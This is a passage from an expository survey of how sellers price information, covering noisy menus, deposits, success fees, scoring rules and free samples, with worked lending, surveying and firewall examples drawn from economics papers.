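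Now suppose the bureau can see the model's prediction for each applicant. It can then offer lenders who have the model a flag on every application the model gets wrong. The flag is worth 0.2 to these lenders because it lets them avoid every mistake. But the bureau flags one application in five whether or not the borrower will repay, so the flag alone contains no information about repayment, and lenders without the model would pay nothing for it. The bureau can sell the flag at 0.2 and full information at 0.5, and collect the whole 0.35.

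The pair (0.8, 0.8) gives the model's error rates but not which applications it gets wrong. Zhao draws this distinction between an experiment and a fuller description of a source, and notes that most earlier work needed only the experiment because it assumed independence. *Selling supplemental information* concludes that correlation makes the sale more efficient and leaves buyers less rent.

Neither assumption fits every sale. To sell corrections, the seller has to know which cases each possible source gets wrong. Data brokers add details such as age and household income to their customers' existing records, but these details will rarely match a buyer's mistakes as closely as marriage did in the concert example. A vendor who assembles training data without seeing the buyer's model is closer to the second assumption, though two datasets that draw on the same public records may well share some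 errors.

### When buyers differ in their stakes

*Screening Frontiers* considers buyers who all think every state equally likely but face different decisions. The decisions treat the states symmetrically, and the buyers can be ranked so that each values every informative experiment more than those below him do. The seller may offer any experiments. Under one condition she should sell only full information, and under another she should offer a range of truth-or-noise experiments, each with its own probability α of revealing the state.

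The conditions compare how much two buyers gain from acting on the same new belief instead of the original one. If, for every pair of buyers, the keener buyer's gain is an increasing, *concave* function of the other's, full information is enough. If the function is strictly *convex* for every pair, a truth-or-noise menu is best. So noise is useful when it destroys a larger share of the value for keener buyers.

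The forecaster who pays a squared fine and the lender in the matching problem illustrate both cases. With suitable units, a truth-or-noise experiment is worth α² to the forecaster and α to the lender. The table shows the effect of cutting α from 1 to 0.5 in two markets.

| Market | Buyer | Value at α = 1 | Value at α = 0.5 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, or matching at double stakes | Less keen: α² | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
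| | Keener: 2α | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Matching, with or without forecasting as well | Less keen: α | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| | Keener: α + α² | 2 | 0.75 | 62.5% |

In the first market, noise would lower the price less keen buyers will pay faster than it would deter keener buyers, so the seller should not add any. In the second, the seller can offer less keen buyers a noisy version without tempting keener buyers as much.

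Suppose that buyers in the second market also privately know the probability t that they will have to forecast, and that t is spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Screening Frontiers* derives the best allocation, in which buyers with t above 1/4 get full information and the rest get the truth with probability α = 1/(2 − 4t), which ranges from 0.5 to 1. The price that supports this allocation is (2α + 1)²/8, or 1.125 for full information and 0.5 for the noisiest version. The seller earns about 1.024 per buyer, compared with 1 from the best single price, so offering noisy versions adds only 2.4%.

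The noise is symmetric here, whereas a seller facing buyers with private beliefs should put it in one state only. These buyers do not lean towards either state, so the seller has no reason to favour one when adding noise. One-sided noise would also be too useful to a buyer who has to forecast as well as match the state. The truth-or-noise experiment with α = 0.5 is (0.75, 0.75), and a buyer who only has to match the state values it as highly as (1, 0.5). The buyer who also has to forecast values (0.75, 0.75) at 0.75 and (1, 0.5) at about 0.83, because some of the messages from (1, 0.5) are conclusive. The symmetric version is therefore less tempting to that buyer.

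If the convexity condition holds, a truth-or-noise menu is best for any distribution of buyer types. The seller needs to know the distribution only to set the prices, which also determine which versions buyers choose.

### Whether to act at all

*Optimal Pricing of Information* (Liu, Shen and Xu, 2022) studies a buyer who can either take an action with an uncertain payoff or do nothing and earn zero. For example, someone thinking of buying a house privately knows how much he likes it, and a surveyor knows its condition. Suppose that buying earns him t + q, where t is his liking for the house net of its price and q measures its condition, and that t and q are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. Without the surveyor's report, he buys whenever t is positive.

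Each buyer would like to know whether q is above −t, the point at which the house becomes worth buying. Liu and colleagues prove that under the best menu, each buyer learns only whether q is above some threshold, which is usually not the one he would choose. Here their formula sets the threshold at −2t for buyers with t between −1/2 and 1/2, at a price of 1/8 − t²/2. The surveyor sells nothing to other buyers.

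A buyer with t = 1/4 learns whether q is above −1/2, although he would prefer to know whether it is above −1/4. If it is above −1/2, he buys, and one time in six the house turns out not to be worth buying. The report is worth 1/8 to him and costs 3/32. The undecided buyer, at t = 0, gets exactly the threshold he wants. His report is worth 1/4 and costs 1/8, so he gains more than any other buyer. Liu and colleagues find that the undecided buyer always gains the most. Without adding random errors, the surveyor shifts the threshold to favour the choice each buyer already leans towards, so her report tells him less that could change his mind.

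With the menu, she earns 1/24 per buyer. The best single price for full information is 1/9, which a third of buyers would pay, so it earns 1/27 per buyer. The menu therefore earns an eighth more. Liu and colleagues show that the advantage can be arbitrarily large for other distributions. But a single price earns at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the best revenue if the distribution of buyers' values for full information has a *monotone hazard rate*. This means that, as the price rises, the share of remaining buyers who drop out at each further small increase never falls.

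The threshold comes from a virtual value, as in the pricing of private beliefs. This virtual value is different for buyers who would do nothing without the information and buyers who would act without it. The seller may have to average the two versions so that buyers at both ends are willing to take part.

### Clients who need different expertise

The buyers discussed so far all want to know about the same state. In *Selling Correlated Information Products* (Hoxha 2024), each of a consultant's clients wants to know whether his own project will succeed. Only the client knows which project he has and how much the right decision is worth to him. A client with a large project might pretend to have a small one to pay the lower fee, but he would then get advice about the small project, which is useful to him only if the two projects tend to succeed or fail together.

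Suppose every project succeeds with probability 2/3, and the right decision earns 1 for a small project and 2 for a large one. A client who goes ahead without advice is right two-thirds of the time, so full information is worth 1/3 to the small client and 2/3 to the large one. Let m be the probability that the two projects have different outcomes. If the large client buys advice about the small project and follows it, he is right with probability 1 − m, so he gains 2(1/3 − m). This gain exceeds the small client's fee of 1/3 only when m is below 1/6. When m is larger, the consultant can charge both clients the full value of accurate advice.

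If m is 1/12, the large client would gain 1/6 by pretending to be small. If at least three-sevenths of the consultant's clients are small, she should then give both clients accurate advice and lower the large client's fee to 1/2. Otherwise she should keep the large client's fee at 2/3 and sell the small client a noisy report, (2/3, 1), for 1/9. This report never recommends a small project that would fail, but it misses a third of those that would succeed.

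Hoxha also solves the model for a continuous range of projects in which neighbouring projects are most alike. A client who pretends his project is slightly smaller saves a little on the fee and gets slightly less suitable advice. The loss from unsuitable advice grows with his stakes. If the fee rises more slowly than this loss as projects get larger, clients with the largest projects have no reason to pretend, so the consultant can charge them the full value. Clients with the smallest projects get noisy reports and also pay full value. Only those in the middle may keep some rent, whereas in most pricing models the buyers with the highest valuations keep the most.

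This may help explain how consultants and tutors charge. If all the projects succeed or fail together, advice about any one of them is equally useful to every client, and under a standard condition on the distribution of clients, the best menu is a single price. Hoxha compares this to a tutor's hourly rate for introductory economics, where every student needs the same lessons. As the projects become unrelated, advice for one client becomes useless to the others, and the consultant can charge each client in proportion to what is at stake.

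## Payments that depend on the message or the outcome

In the menus described so far, the price may not depend on the state, the message or what the buyer does afterwards, a restriction that Falconer and colleagues state explicitly. Without this restriction, a seller can often collect more, and she can do so without adding noise. But the price itself may then reveal the information she is trying to sell.

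The simplest fixed-price sale is the sealed envelope, which offers full information at one price. In an example adapted from Babaioff and colleagues, a lender earns 1 for lending to a repayer or refusing a defaulter, earns nothing for refusing a repayer, and loses 8 for lending to a defaulter. He therefore lends only if he believes the probability of repayment, p, is above 0.9. Half of all borrowers repay, and each lender has a private clue that is right 60% of the time, so half the lenders have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0.4. Without more information, both groups refuse everyone. Full information lets them lend to the repayers, so it is worth 0.6 to the optimists and 0.4 to the pessimists. The best price for the envelope is 0.4, which everyone pays, and the seller cannot earn more with any menu of noisy versions at fixed prices.

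### When the bill gives the answer away

Suppose the credit bureau opens the file first, then charges 1 if the borrower will repay and nothing if he will default. Both lenders face the same charges, but an optimist expects to pay 0.6 and a pessimist 0.4 because they disagree about how likely repayment is. Each therefore pays his full value on average, and the bureau earns 0.5.

This works only if the lender has bound himself to pay. Otherwise he can infer from a bill for 1 that the borrower will repay, and make the loan without paying the bureau. Sending the report before the bill doesn't help, because he can read the report and leave. Babaioff and colleagues call a buyer *committed* if he can be held to the agreed procedure until the end, and *uncommitted* if he may leave at any point.

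A deposit can remove the buyer's incentive to leave early. The lender pays 1 in advance, and the bureau returns it if the borrower will default and keeps it if he will repay, so the lender saves nothing by leaving early. Babaioff and colleagues point out that every buyer must then be able to make a large payment, even if he ends up owing little or nothing. A third party can also help. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Selling Information*, study an agent who sells proof of her own competence. She collects only part of its value by selling it gradually, but collects the maximum with a third party's help.

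If the price depends on the message, both sides must be able to prove which message the seller sent, and the buyer needs a reason to trust it. A bureau with a fixed price gains nothing by lying, but this one earns 1 for every "will repay" and nothing for every "will default". Babaioff and colleagues assume that the seller follows her own procedure faithfully, which is a stronger assumption here than with prices fixed in advance, because she can now profit from lying.

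### Four ways to charge

Babaioff and colleagues compare four classes of sale, each including the one before it. The table gives the highest revenue in each class for the cautious lenders and for the earlier pair in the matching problem, an optimist at 2/3 and a sceptic at 1/6. Both types are assumed to be equally common, to have accurate beliefs and to be committed.

| Class | Cautious lenders (0.6 and 0.4) | Matching problem (2/3 and 1/6) |
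|---|---|---|
| Sealed envelope at one price | 0.40 | 0.167 |
| Menu of messages, paid for in advance | 0.40 | 0.222 |
| Payment after the message, never negative | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Any procedure, with payments in both directions | 0.50 | 0.250 |

In the matching problem, the seller reveals the state and charges 4/9 if it is A and 1/9 if it is B. The optimist expects to pay 1/3 and the sceptic 1/6, which is what full information is worth to each. Under the best menu with fixed prices, the seller had to give the sceptic a noisy report to keep the optimist from buying the cheaper version. Here both can buy the same report, because the optimist thinks A is more likely and so expects to pay more.

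With n types of buyer, revenue in all four classes is at most n times that of the best single price, the same limit as for menus earlier. This is because at least one type must account for 1/n or more of the total value, and the seller can set the envelope's price at what that type would pay. Babaioff and colleagues show that each step up the table can still multiply revenue by an amount proportional to n. In all their examples, as in the earlier worst case for menus, values double from one type to the next while the number of buyers halves.

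In the example that separates the envelope from the menu, buyers with more at stake need more certainty. The version of the message meant for a given type leaves a tiny doubt that he can tolerate but that makes it worthless to everyone with more at stake. Buyers with less at stake find it too expensive. Each type therefore pays nearly his full value.

The next gap appears when the seller's data also show which type of buyer she is facing. For example, a bureau that can see a lender's size can base his bill on it, and the bill reveals nothing to him because he already knows his size. The bureau cannot use this knowledge in a menu with fixed prices. The last gap is between payments that only go to the seller and payments in both directions. It requires only a slight correlation between the buyers' beliefs and the state, and it is the least practical of the three.

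### When one round is enough

A seller gains nothing by spreading the sale over many rounds of messages and payments if the buyer is committed. She can instead ask for his type at the start, work out privately how the conversation would have ended, and send him the final message together with the total bill. He faces the same messages and bills, so he has no new reason to lie about his type.

An uncommitted buyer has to pay before he gets the message, so his bill cannot depend on it. Babaioff and colleagues prove that this restriction does not reduce the seller's revenue if the buyer's type is independent of the state, as when all buyers share a belief and differ only in their payoffs. Buyers who take part in the same way then expect the same average bill, so the seller can charge that average in advance.

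The argument fails for the cautious lenders. An optimist and a pessimist who behave identically in a conversation expect to pay different amounts because they expect different messages, so no single advance payment can replace both amounts.

For these lenders, two rounds do earn more than one. The bureau offers a choice:

- Pay 0.533 now for full information.
- Start with a free check, which catches five defaulters in six and never flags a repayer. If the check finds nothing, pay 0.8 for the full answer.

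Out of 100 borrowers, the pessimist expects 40 to repay and 60 to default. The check clears all the repayers and 10 of the defaulters, so he believes a cleared borrower will repay with probability 0.8, which is still too low for him to lend. The full answer is now worth 0.8 to him, and he pays that much for it. He expects the check to clear half of the borrowers, so he expects to pay 0.4 on average, which is the full value of the information to him.

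The optimist expects the check to clear two-thirds of his borrowers, so the same route would cost him 0.5333 on average. He takes the immediate sale because its price, 0.533, is slightly lower. The bureau earns about 0.467, compared with 0.4 from the best single round and 0.5 from committed lenders.

The free check has to be useful to the bureau but not to the lender. After a clear result, the optimist's belief is exactly 0.9, where he is indifferent about lending. If the check caught any more of the defaulters, he would expect to profit from lending after a clear result and could leave without paying.

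If the bureau never pays the lender anything back, it cannot earn the full 0.5 through any conversation. To collect nearly 0.4 from pessimists, the bureau must give them almost full information, and an optimist who pretends to be a pessimist can then get that information for well under 0.6. Babaioff and colleagues left open the problem of finding the best procedure for uncommitted buyers without such repayments.

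### Collecting everything, and what it takes

The bills of 1 and 0, and of 4/9 and 1/9, come from the same calculation. Let two types have beliefs p₁ and p₂ and value full information at v₁ and v₂. The seller looks for a bill t_A in state A and t_B in state B such that

p₁t_A + (1 − p₁)t_B = v₁ and p₂t_A + (1 − p₂)t_B = v₂.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

t_A − t_B = (v₁ − v₂)/(p₁ − p₂).

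With more types there is one equation for each type and one unknown bill for each state. Babaioff and colleagues prove that a single contract collects the buyers' entire gain if these equations are independent of one another, which requires at least as many states as types. They adapted the idea from work by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean in the 1980s on auctions in which the bidders' private information is correlated. (If the buyers' beliefs are not accurate, the seller's actual revenue will differ from what they expect to pay. Staged sales can also exploit disagreement about the odds.)

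The formula divides by the difference in beliefs, so the bills become enormous when two buyers nearly agree about the state but value the information differently.

Babaioff and colleagues illustrate this with a locked box and two keys, only one of which opens it. The buyer may try one key. The contents are worth 3 to one type of buyer and 5 to the other, and the seller knows which key is right. If both types consider the keys equally likely, her information is worth 1.5 to one and 2.5 to the other, and she can do no better than charge 1.5, which both pay. If one type instead gives the first key a probability of 0.50002 and the other gives it 0.49998, she can in theory collect the full value, an average of 2. But her charges for naming the first key and for naming the second must then differ by about 1/0.00004, or 25,000.

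The published solution makes the buyer pay 25,004 if one key is right and gives him 24,996 if the other is. *Selling Information Through Consulting* (Chen, Xu and Zheng, 2019) describes this as a deposit of 25,004, for which the buyer gets back either nothing or 50,000. His payoffs in this problem lie between 0 and 5, and the seller earns at most 2. The published payments are twice what they should be. The first buyer would pay 3 on average for information worth 1.5, so he would refuse. The correct deposit is about 12,500, with a return of either nothing or about 25,000, which is hardly more practical.

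The scheme requires a buyer who is willing to risk 12,500 for an average gain of zero. It also requires the seller to know the buyer's beliefs almost exactly. If the seller's estimate of the buyer's probability is off by 0.0001, the buyer's expected payment changes by 2.5, which is at least as much as the information is worth to either type. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) studies agents who may hold any belief in a set. If the expected payment must equal an agent's value under every belief in the set, and the set is rich enough, the payment cannot vary with the state, and full extraction is typically impossible.

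### Budgets, deposits and refunds

Chen and colleagues address these problems by limiting what each side can pay. If the buyer and the seller of the key can each pay at most 10, the bills for the two keys differ by at most 20. The two buyers' expected bills for the same contract then differ by at most 0.0008, and the advantage of making the price depend on the state almost disappears.

In Chen and colleagues' model, the seller acts as a consultant. The client describes his situation, and she recommends an action instead of handing over data. The recommendation must satisfy obedience, meaning that the client expects to do best by following it. Chen and colleagues prove that some sale of this form is always the most profitable, even when the seller could use many rounds of conversation, though the method of payment changes with the circumstances.

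If the client's type is independent of the state and the consultant knows his budget, she needs only a fixed fee in advance. A hidden budget makes a deposit useful even when the fee does not depend on the message. Suppose the contents of the box are worth $120 to one client, who has $50 to spend, and $80 to another, who has $100. Both think the keys equally likely, so the right answer is worth $60 to the first and $40 to the second. With a single payment the consultant can do no better than charge everyone $40. She can instead offer two ways to pay:

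- Pay $50.
- Pay $100 and get $61 back.

The first client would prefer to pay a net price of $39, but he cannot put up the $100 deposit. The second client can, so the consultant earns an average of $44.50. Paying the deposit proves that a client has money, and the client with more money gets the lower price.

When the client's private information is correlated with the state, the payment has to depend on the recommendation. The client deposits his whole budget. When the consultant gives her advice, she either keeps the deposit or returns it and adds her entire budget. Intermediate refunds are unnecessary because a risk-neutral client is equally happy with a lottery between these two extremes that has the same average. The cautious lender's deposit of 1 was part of a sale of this kind, in which the bureau put up no money of its own.

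This also means the consultant needs at most two messages per action, because she can merge messages that recommend the same action and carry the same refund, as with menus. Chen and colleagues can then compute the best sale with one linear program of manageable size, using the technique that Cai and Velegkas borrowed.

Budgets keep the sums realistic, but the client must still risk all his money on the consultant's honesty, because she chooses the message that determines whether she keeps the money or returns it.

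### Fees for acting on the advice

A seller may find it easier to observe what the buyer does than to prove what she told him, and she can charge a fee that depends on his action. In the matching problem, suppose the lender first says whether he would lend or refuse without more information. The seller then gives him full information and charges him slightly less than 1 if he does the opposite of what he said. He still gains a little by changing his decision when the information shows it was wrong, so he changes it. The information is worth the probability that it will correct his decision, and he pays almost 1 each time it does, so the seller collects almost its full value. He does not gain by misstating his plan, because he would then pay in the more likely state. If beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the seller earns almost 1/4 per lender, compared with 1/8 from the best menu with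 fixed prices.

That fee works for every belief because the seller knows how much a correct decision earns. Esö and Szentes (2007), in *The Price of Advice*, study a client who knows more than his consultant about what a project is worth to him. The consultant can give him information that refines his estimate, but she may not know how the estimate will change. A headhunter, for example, can describe a candidate without knowing which secret project the candidate would run. The headhunter sees whether the client hires the candidate, so the contract can depend on that.

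Their best contract is a menu of upfront fees, each paired with a premium that the client pays if he goes ahead. The premium may be negative, making it a rebate. More optimistic clients choose a higher fee and a lower premium, because they are more likely to go ahead and so care more about the premium.

The earlier example of the surveyor fits this contract neatly. There a buyer gained t + q from a house, his private liking for it plus its condition, and the surveyor told him only whether q was above a threshold. With fees that depend on the purchase, she can give every paying buyer the full report. Esö and Szentes's formulas lead to these terms:

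| Buyer's liking, t | Upfront fee | If he buys the house | He buys if q exceeds | Average total payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/4 | 1/32 | pays another 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/32 |
| 0 | 1/8 | pays nothing more | 0 | 1/8 |
| 1/4 | 9/32 | gets 1/4 back | −1/2 | 3/32 |

Purchases and average payments are the same as under the thresholds, so the surveyor again earns 1/24 per buyer. But she no longer has to withhold anything, or even know whether the report is good news. The buyer at t = 1/4 learns exactly which houses are not worth buying, but the rebate makes him buy some of them anyway.

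This is an instance of Esö and Szentes's main result. The consultant earns as much as she would if she could see exactly how her advice changed the client's estimate. The client keeps some rent for what he knew before they met, but none for what she tells him. The result requires a regularity condition on the spread of clients' estimates. The condition is stricter if she cannot see the effect of her advice, because a client who misstated his estimate can then adjust his decision after hearing the advice.

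Esö and Szentes suggest that their model may explain the success fees that advisers charge buyers in mergers. Such a fee is due when the deal closes, so it depends on the client's decision to go through with the merger, not on whether the merger turns out well. It is easy to verify whether a merger has closed. If the client's decision were hidden, the client would always claim that the advice had made no difference. The model also assumes that the consultant cannot distort what she discloses. Without that assumption, an adviser with a success fee has a reason to make the target look attractive.

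### Payments tied to the state itself

A payment can depend on the state only if both sides eventually observe it. This rules out such payments for many loan decisions, because nobody learns whether a refused borrower would have repaid. Where the state does become known, economists have mostly used these payments to solve the opposite problem, in which the buyer sets the terms and wants the seller to be honest.

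Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe an investor who asks an analyst for the probability that a project will succeed. She commits to a *scoring rule*, which sets the analyst's pay according to the forecast and the outcome. The rule is *proper* if the analyst can do no better than report the true belief. One example is

100[1 − (r − x)²],

where r is the forecast and x is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It is the squared fine from the earlier forecasting example, turned into a payment. An analyst who believes in success with probability 0.75 and says so gets 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A forecast of 0.5 pays 75 in either case. The honest forecast is better on average, but an analyst who dislikes risk enough will prefer the certain 75 and report 0.5.

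An investor who knows how much the analyst dislikes risk can adjust the payments so that the analyst reports honestly, but an investor who doesn't know this can learn much less. Liu and Saona assume a standard form of risk aversion and look for rules that are proper at every degree of it. Except for forecasts of complete certainty, such a rule must either ignore the forecast or pay one amount if the outcome the analyst called more likely occurs and a lower amount if it doesn't. The investor then learns at most which outcome the analyst considers more likely, not its exact probability. Liu and Saona cite work by Nicolas Lambert showing that random draws for fixed prizes can recover that probability.

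The analyst also needs a reason to do the research. Suppose that success has a prior probability of 0.7, that research amounts to the experiment (0.9, 0.8), and that every payment must lie between 0 and 1. Under the quadratic rule, scaled to fit, research raises the analyst's expected pay from 0.79 to 0.89, so the analyst will do it only if it costs less than about 0.10. The investor can do better by offering a choice of two bets:

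- Receive 3/7 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails.
- Receive 1 if it fails and nothing if it succeeds.

Without research, each bet is worth 0.3. With it, the analyst can pick the right bet more often and expects 0.51, so research is worthwhile at any cost up to 0.21. The investor also pays less on average. Liu and Saona find that rules of this kind, with a kink at the prior, give a risk-neutral analyst the strongest incentive to learn. They find a similar structure for risk-averse analysts. But the analyst's choice shows the investor only whether the research pointed above or below 0.7, and a buyer who needs a belief above 0.9 before acting would want to know more.

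A scoring rule could also get a buyer to reveal his private belief before a sale, but a standard one is poorly suited to collecting his gain. *Elicitability* (2025) explains that Crémer and McLean did not use the quadratic rule because it gives the designer very little control over how much each type expects to receive. Preston McAfee and Philip Reny showed that the designer needs that control. If she can make the expected payment vary across types in any pattern, she can set a participation fee that exactly offsets each participant's gain.

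When nobody will observe the state, the payment must depend on something else people can check. In *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025), a planner who cannot tie payments to the state asks people to predict summary statistics of the others' reports and scores the predictions with a proper scoring rule. She can verify the reports because she collects them herself, and people have a reason to acquire information as long as it helps them predict one another's reports.

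## Selling in stages, free samples and disagreement about the odds

In the last section, a credit bureau earned more from two rounds than from one because it did not know whether it faced an optimist or a pessimist. Förster and Närmann's *Sequential Information Selling* also studies a seller who offers a series of priced tests to a buyer with private information. A seller who already knows the buyer's belief does not need stages to tell optimists from pessimists. Whether she still gains from selling in stages depends mainly on whether she shares that belief.

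### When buyer and seller agree

Suppose the lender and the bureau both put the probability of repayment at 0.7. The bureau can sell full information for 0.3, or it can first sell the report (0.9, 0.8) for 0.17 and then sell full information for the most the lender will still pay. That is 6/69 after a good report and 7/31 after a bad one. The lender expects 69 good reports and 31 bad ones in 100, so the second sale brings in an expected 0.13 and the total is again 0.3.

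The lender will not pay more for the report just because a better product follows, since he expects the bureau to charge him the full value of that product too. His original valuation of 0.3 already includes both payments. Milchtaich (2026) argues more generally, in *Freemium Model for Information Provision*, that the seller can combine any series of paid messages into a single message that brings in the same revenue.

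Giving away the report (0.9, 0.8) would cost the bureau 0.17. Giving away the experiment (4/7, 1) would cost it nothing, because that experiment is worth exactly nothing to this lender. After the free message, the lender either knows that the borrower will repay or is undecided, and an undecided lender pays 1/2 for full information. He expects to be undecided 60 times in 100, so the bureau still earns 0.3. The free sample raises the price and lowers the chance of a sale in the same proportion. Milchtaich proves that free information never raises revenue when the two sides share a prior and the buyer faces a decision on his own.

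It can raise revenue when several people act on the same information. In Milchtaich's example, two investors each choose between two firms, one of which will succeed. The successful firm pays 1, which the investors split if both chose it. At even odds, each picks at random, and together they earn 3/4 on average because both pick the loser one time in four. Full information would raise this to 1, so they would pay 1/4 for it.

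Now the seller publishes a free hint that is right two times in three. Both investors follow it, so together they earn only 2/3 without the full answer, and they will pay 1/3 for it. The hint lowers their earnings by 1/12, which is what the seller gains. Milchtaich proves that the buyers' direct loss from free information is at least as large as the seller's gain. They would refuse the information if they could, so she has to make it public. In this example she could also earn 1/3 just by threatening to publish the hint.

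### A free test for a confident buyer

Rivera Mora and Rodriguez (2025), in *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement*, return to a single buyer but give the buyer and seller different beliefs. The buyer is a manager with a matching problem: he must decide whether to update a firewall without knowing whether his firm's data are vulnerable or safe. He gives one of these states, A, a probability of 0.9. The seller doesn't know the state either, but gives A a probability of 0.5. Each knows the other's belief and keeps their own anyway. They agree on how every test works.

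If she can make only one offer, the seller gets 1/10, the manager's value for full information. With two periods she can do the following:

1. She runs a free test, (8/9, 1). In state B it always casts doubt on A. In state A it casts doubt one time in nine and otherwise proves A.
2. If the test casts doubt, she offers full information for 1/2.

The manager believes that 90 cases in 100 are in state A and 10 are in state B. The test gives a doubtful result in 10 of the state A cases and all 10 of the state B cases, so after a doubtful result he considers the states equally likely and pays 1/2. He expects this to happen 20 times in 100, so he expects to pay 1/10 on average, the same as in the single sale.

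Out of 100 cases, the seller expects 50 in state B, all of which produce doubt, and 50 in state A, about 5.6 of which produce doubt. She therefore expects to sell full information with probability 5/9 and earn 5/18, or about 0.278. She thinks the manager underestimates how often he will want to know more.

By the manager's own belief, the free test cannot improve his decision, because it leaves him either certain of A or indifferent between his actions. The seller could charge for a more informative first test, but Rivera Mora and Rodriguez show that any positive price in the first period would lower her total revenue here. They suggest that this explains why lawyers, physicians and financial advisers give free first consultations to clients who undervalue advice.

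The explanation works only if the seller and the manager still disagree once both know that they do. If the seller's 0.5 came from records of similar firms, learning of it would give the manager a reason to move towards it, and the gap would narrow. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez have in mind disagreement that comes from overconfidence or different views of the world rather than different evidence.

### What each extra period adds

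After a doubtful result, the manager gives A a probability of 1/2, but the seller now gives it only 0.1. They still disagree, so she can use the same idea again. With three periods, she follows the free test with a second test, about (0.59, 1), priced at 0.293. If the second test doesn't prove A, she sells full information for another 0.293. She expects to earn about 0.316 in total, while the manager still expects to pay 0.1. As the number of periods grows, her expected revenue in this example approaches about 0.364.

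The step after the free test also applies to a buyer who starts out undecided when the seller is 90% sure of one state. He already values full information at 1/2, the most any buyer can in the matching problem. Yet the seller expects to earn 0.569 from two paid stages. She expects him to buy the second stage 94% of the time, while he expects to buy it only 71% of the time.

Rivera Mora and Rodriguez prove the general pattern using r, the ratio of the seller's probability for a state to the buyer's. In the firewall example, r is 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 for state A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for state B.

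- If the priors are the same, r is 1 everywhere, and extra periods add nothing.
- If the priors differ, two periods earn strictly more than one.
- If r is different for every state, each additional period strictly raises revenue.

When r is the same for several states, the buyer and seller can come to agree on the odds before they know the state, and adding periods may then bring no further gain. Suppose a buyer must bet for or against an event that may be irrelevant to him. He wins 1 if he is right, loses 1 if he is wrong, and gets nothing if the event is irrelevant. He gives irrelevance a probability of 1/2 and the seller gives it 1/5, but both consider the two relevant states equally likely. Selling the full answer in a single sale earns 1/2. If the seller first reveals for free whether the event is relevant, and then charges 1 for the full answer when it is, she expects to earn 4/5. A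 third period would not help, because after the free disclosure they agree on the odds of whatever is still unknown.

With any number of periods, revenue cannot exceed the one-period price multiplied by the highest value of r. For the firewall, this limit is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. It comes from a contract, unavailable in the staged game, in which the seller reveals the state and charges 1 if it is B and nothing if it is A. The manager would expect to pay 0.1, while the seller would expect to receive 0.5. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez prove that no sequence of tests can earn more than the best contract of this kind.

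For the firewall, staged sales never come close to that limit, because the seller would like the manager to pay only in state B. If the manager knew he would pay only in that state, he could infer the state from a request for payment. So he must sometimes pay in state A as well.

The limit also depends on only the buyer making payments. If the seller could pay him too, they could bet on the state, which has little to do with the value of information. For example, he might pay her 1 in state B and receive 1/9 in state A, which he considers a fair bet. She expects to gain 0.44, and ten times as much if they raise the stakes tenfold.

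### The best free advertisement

Zheng and Chen (2021), in *Optimal Advertising for Information Products*, had already worked out the best free sample for a simpler case, in which the seller sells only full information but can first release a free message and then set a price that depends on it. She commits to this rule before she sees the state. In one example, a flight-tracking service tells travellers for free whether a delay will exceed six hours and charges for the exact length.

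Let p be the buyer's belief before the free message, s the seller's, and q the buyer's belief after it. The best price after the message is what he would then lose, on average, by not knowing the state:

C(q) = Σᵢ qᵢ maxⱼ uᵢⱼ − maxⱼ Σᵢ qᵢ uᵢⱼ.

This is the *cost of uncertainty*. In the matching problem it is the familiar min(q, 1 − q). The seller also needs to know how often she will collect this price. If the buyer gives a message probability φ, and it moves his belief to q, the probability of that message in state i must be φqᵢ/pᵢ. Weighting the states by the seller's beliefs instead of the buyer's gives φR(q), where

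R(q) = Σᵢ sᵢqᵢ/pᵢ.

The *likelihood ratio* R(q) is the seller's probability that the buyer will hold belief q, divided by the buyer's own probability that he will. Her expected revenue is therefore the average of R(q)C(q) over the beliefs her free message can produce, weighted by the buyer's probabilities.

Those beliefs must average to p, but she can otherwise choose them freely. With two states, she can find the best choice by drawing R(q)C(q) as a curve and stretching a string tightly over the top. The string is the curve's *concave closure*, and its height at p is the highest revenue she can expect. If the string touches the curve at p, she should sell without a free sample. If it is above the curve at p, she should first send a free message that moves the buyer's belief to one of the two nearest points, one on each side of p, where the string touches the curve.

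In Zheng and Chen's example, the buyer gives one state probability 0.8 and the seller gives it 0.5. Without a sample, the seller earns 0.2. At a belief of 1/2, R is 25/16 and C is 1/2, so the curve's height is 25/32. At a belief of 1, the curve's height is zero. The buyer's 0.8 lies three-fifths of the way from 1/2 to 1, so the string's height there is two-fifths of 25/32, or 5/16. When the state the buyer thinks likelier occurs, the best advertisement reveals it three-quarters of the time. In all other cases, it leaves the buyer undecided between the two states.

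Drawing the same curve for the manager with belief 0.9 gives 5/18, because Rivera Mora and Rodriguez's first test was free anyway. But when the buyer is undecided and the seller is 90% sure, the string touches the curve at 1/2, so a free sample adds nothing, and the extra 0.069 comes from charging for the first test.

If the two sides share a prior, R is always 1 and the curve is just C, which is concave. The string then lies on the curve everywhere, which again shows why free samples cannot help. With different priors, the product of R and C can bend upwards where both rise together. A free sample raises the seller's expected revenue there because spreading the buyer's belief produces high prices in the cases whose likelihood the seller thinks the buyer underestimates.

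With many states, the best advertisement can't be found by drawing a curve. Zheng and Chen prove that finding it is NP-hard in general, though a convex program finds it in polynomial time if either the number of states or the number of actions is fixed. They also show that there is always a best advertisement that leaves the buyer with at most 2m possible states, where m is the number of actions. A traveller with three options would therefore never need to be left with more than six possible delays after the free message. If buyers have many different beliefs, even finding an advertisement that guarantees a fixed fraction of the best revenue is NP-hard.

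### Would a ban on free samples help the buyer?

Rivera Mora and Rodriguez consider a regulator who cares more about the buyer than the seller and whose prior lies between theirs. The manager learns the state under either kind of sale, so the regulator only has to compare what the manager pays. Buyer and seller agree on the average payment within each state and disagree only about how likely the states are, so the regulator's estimate of the payment lies between the manager's 0.1 and the seller's 0.278. This estimate rises with each period that raises the seller's expected revenue, so the regulator should allow only one period and ban staged sales, including free first tests.

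Whether the manager would benefit depends on how often state A really occurs. The table shows his average net gain compared with buying nothing and acting on A.

| How often A occurs | One sale at 0.1 | Free test, then full information at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
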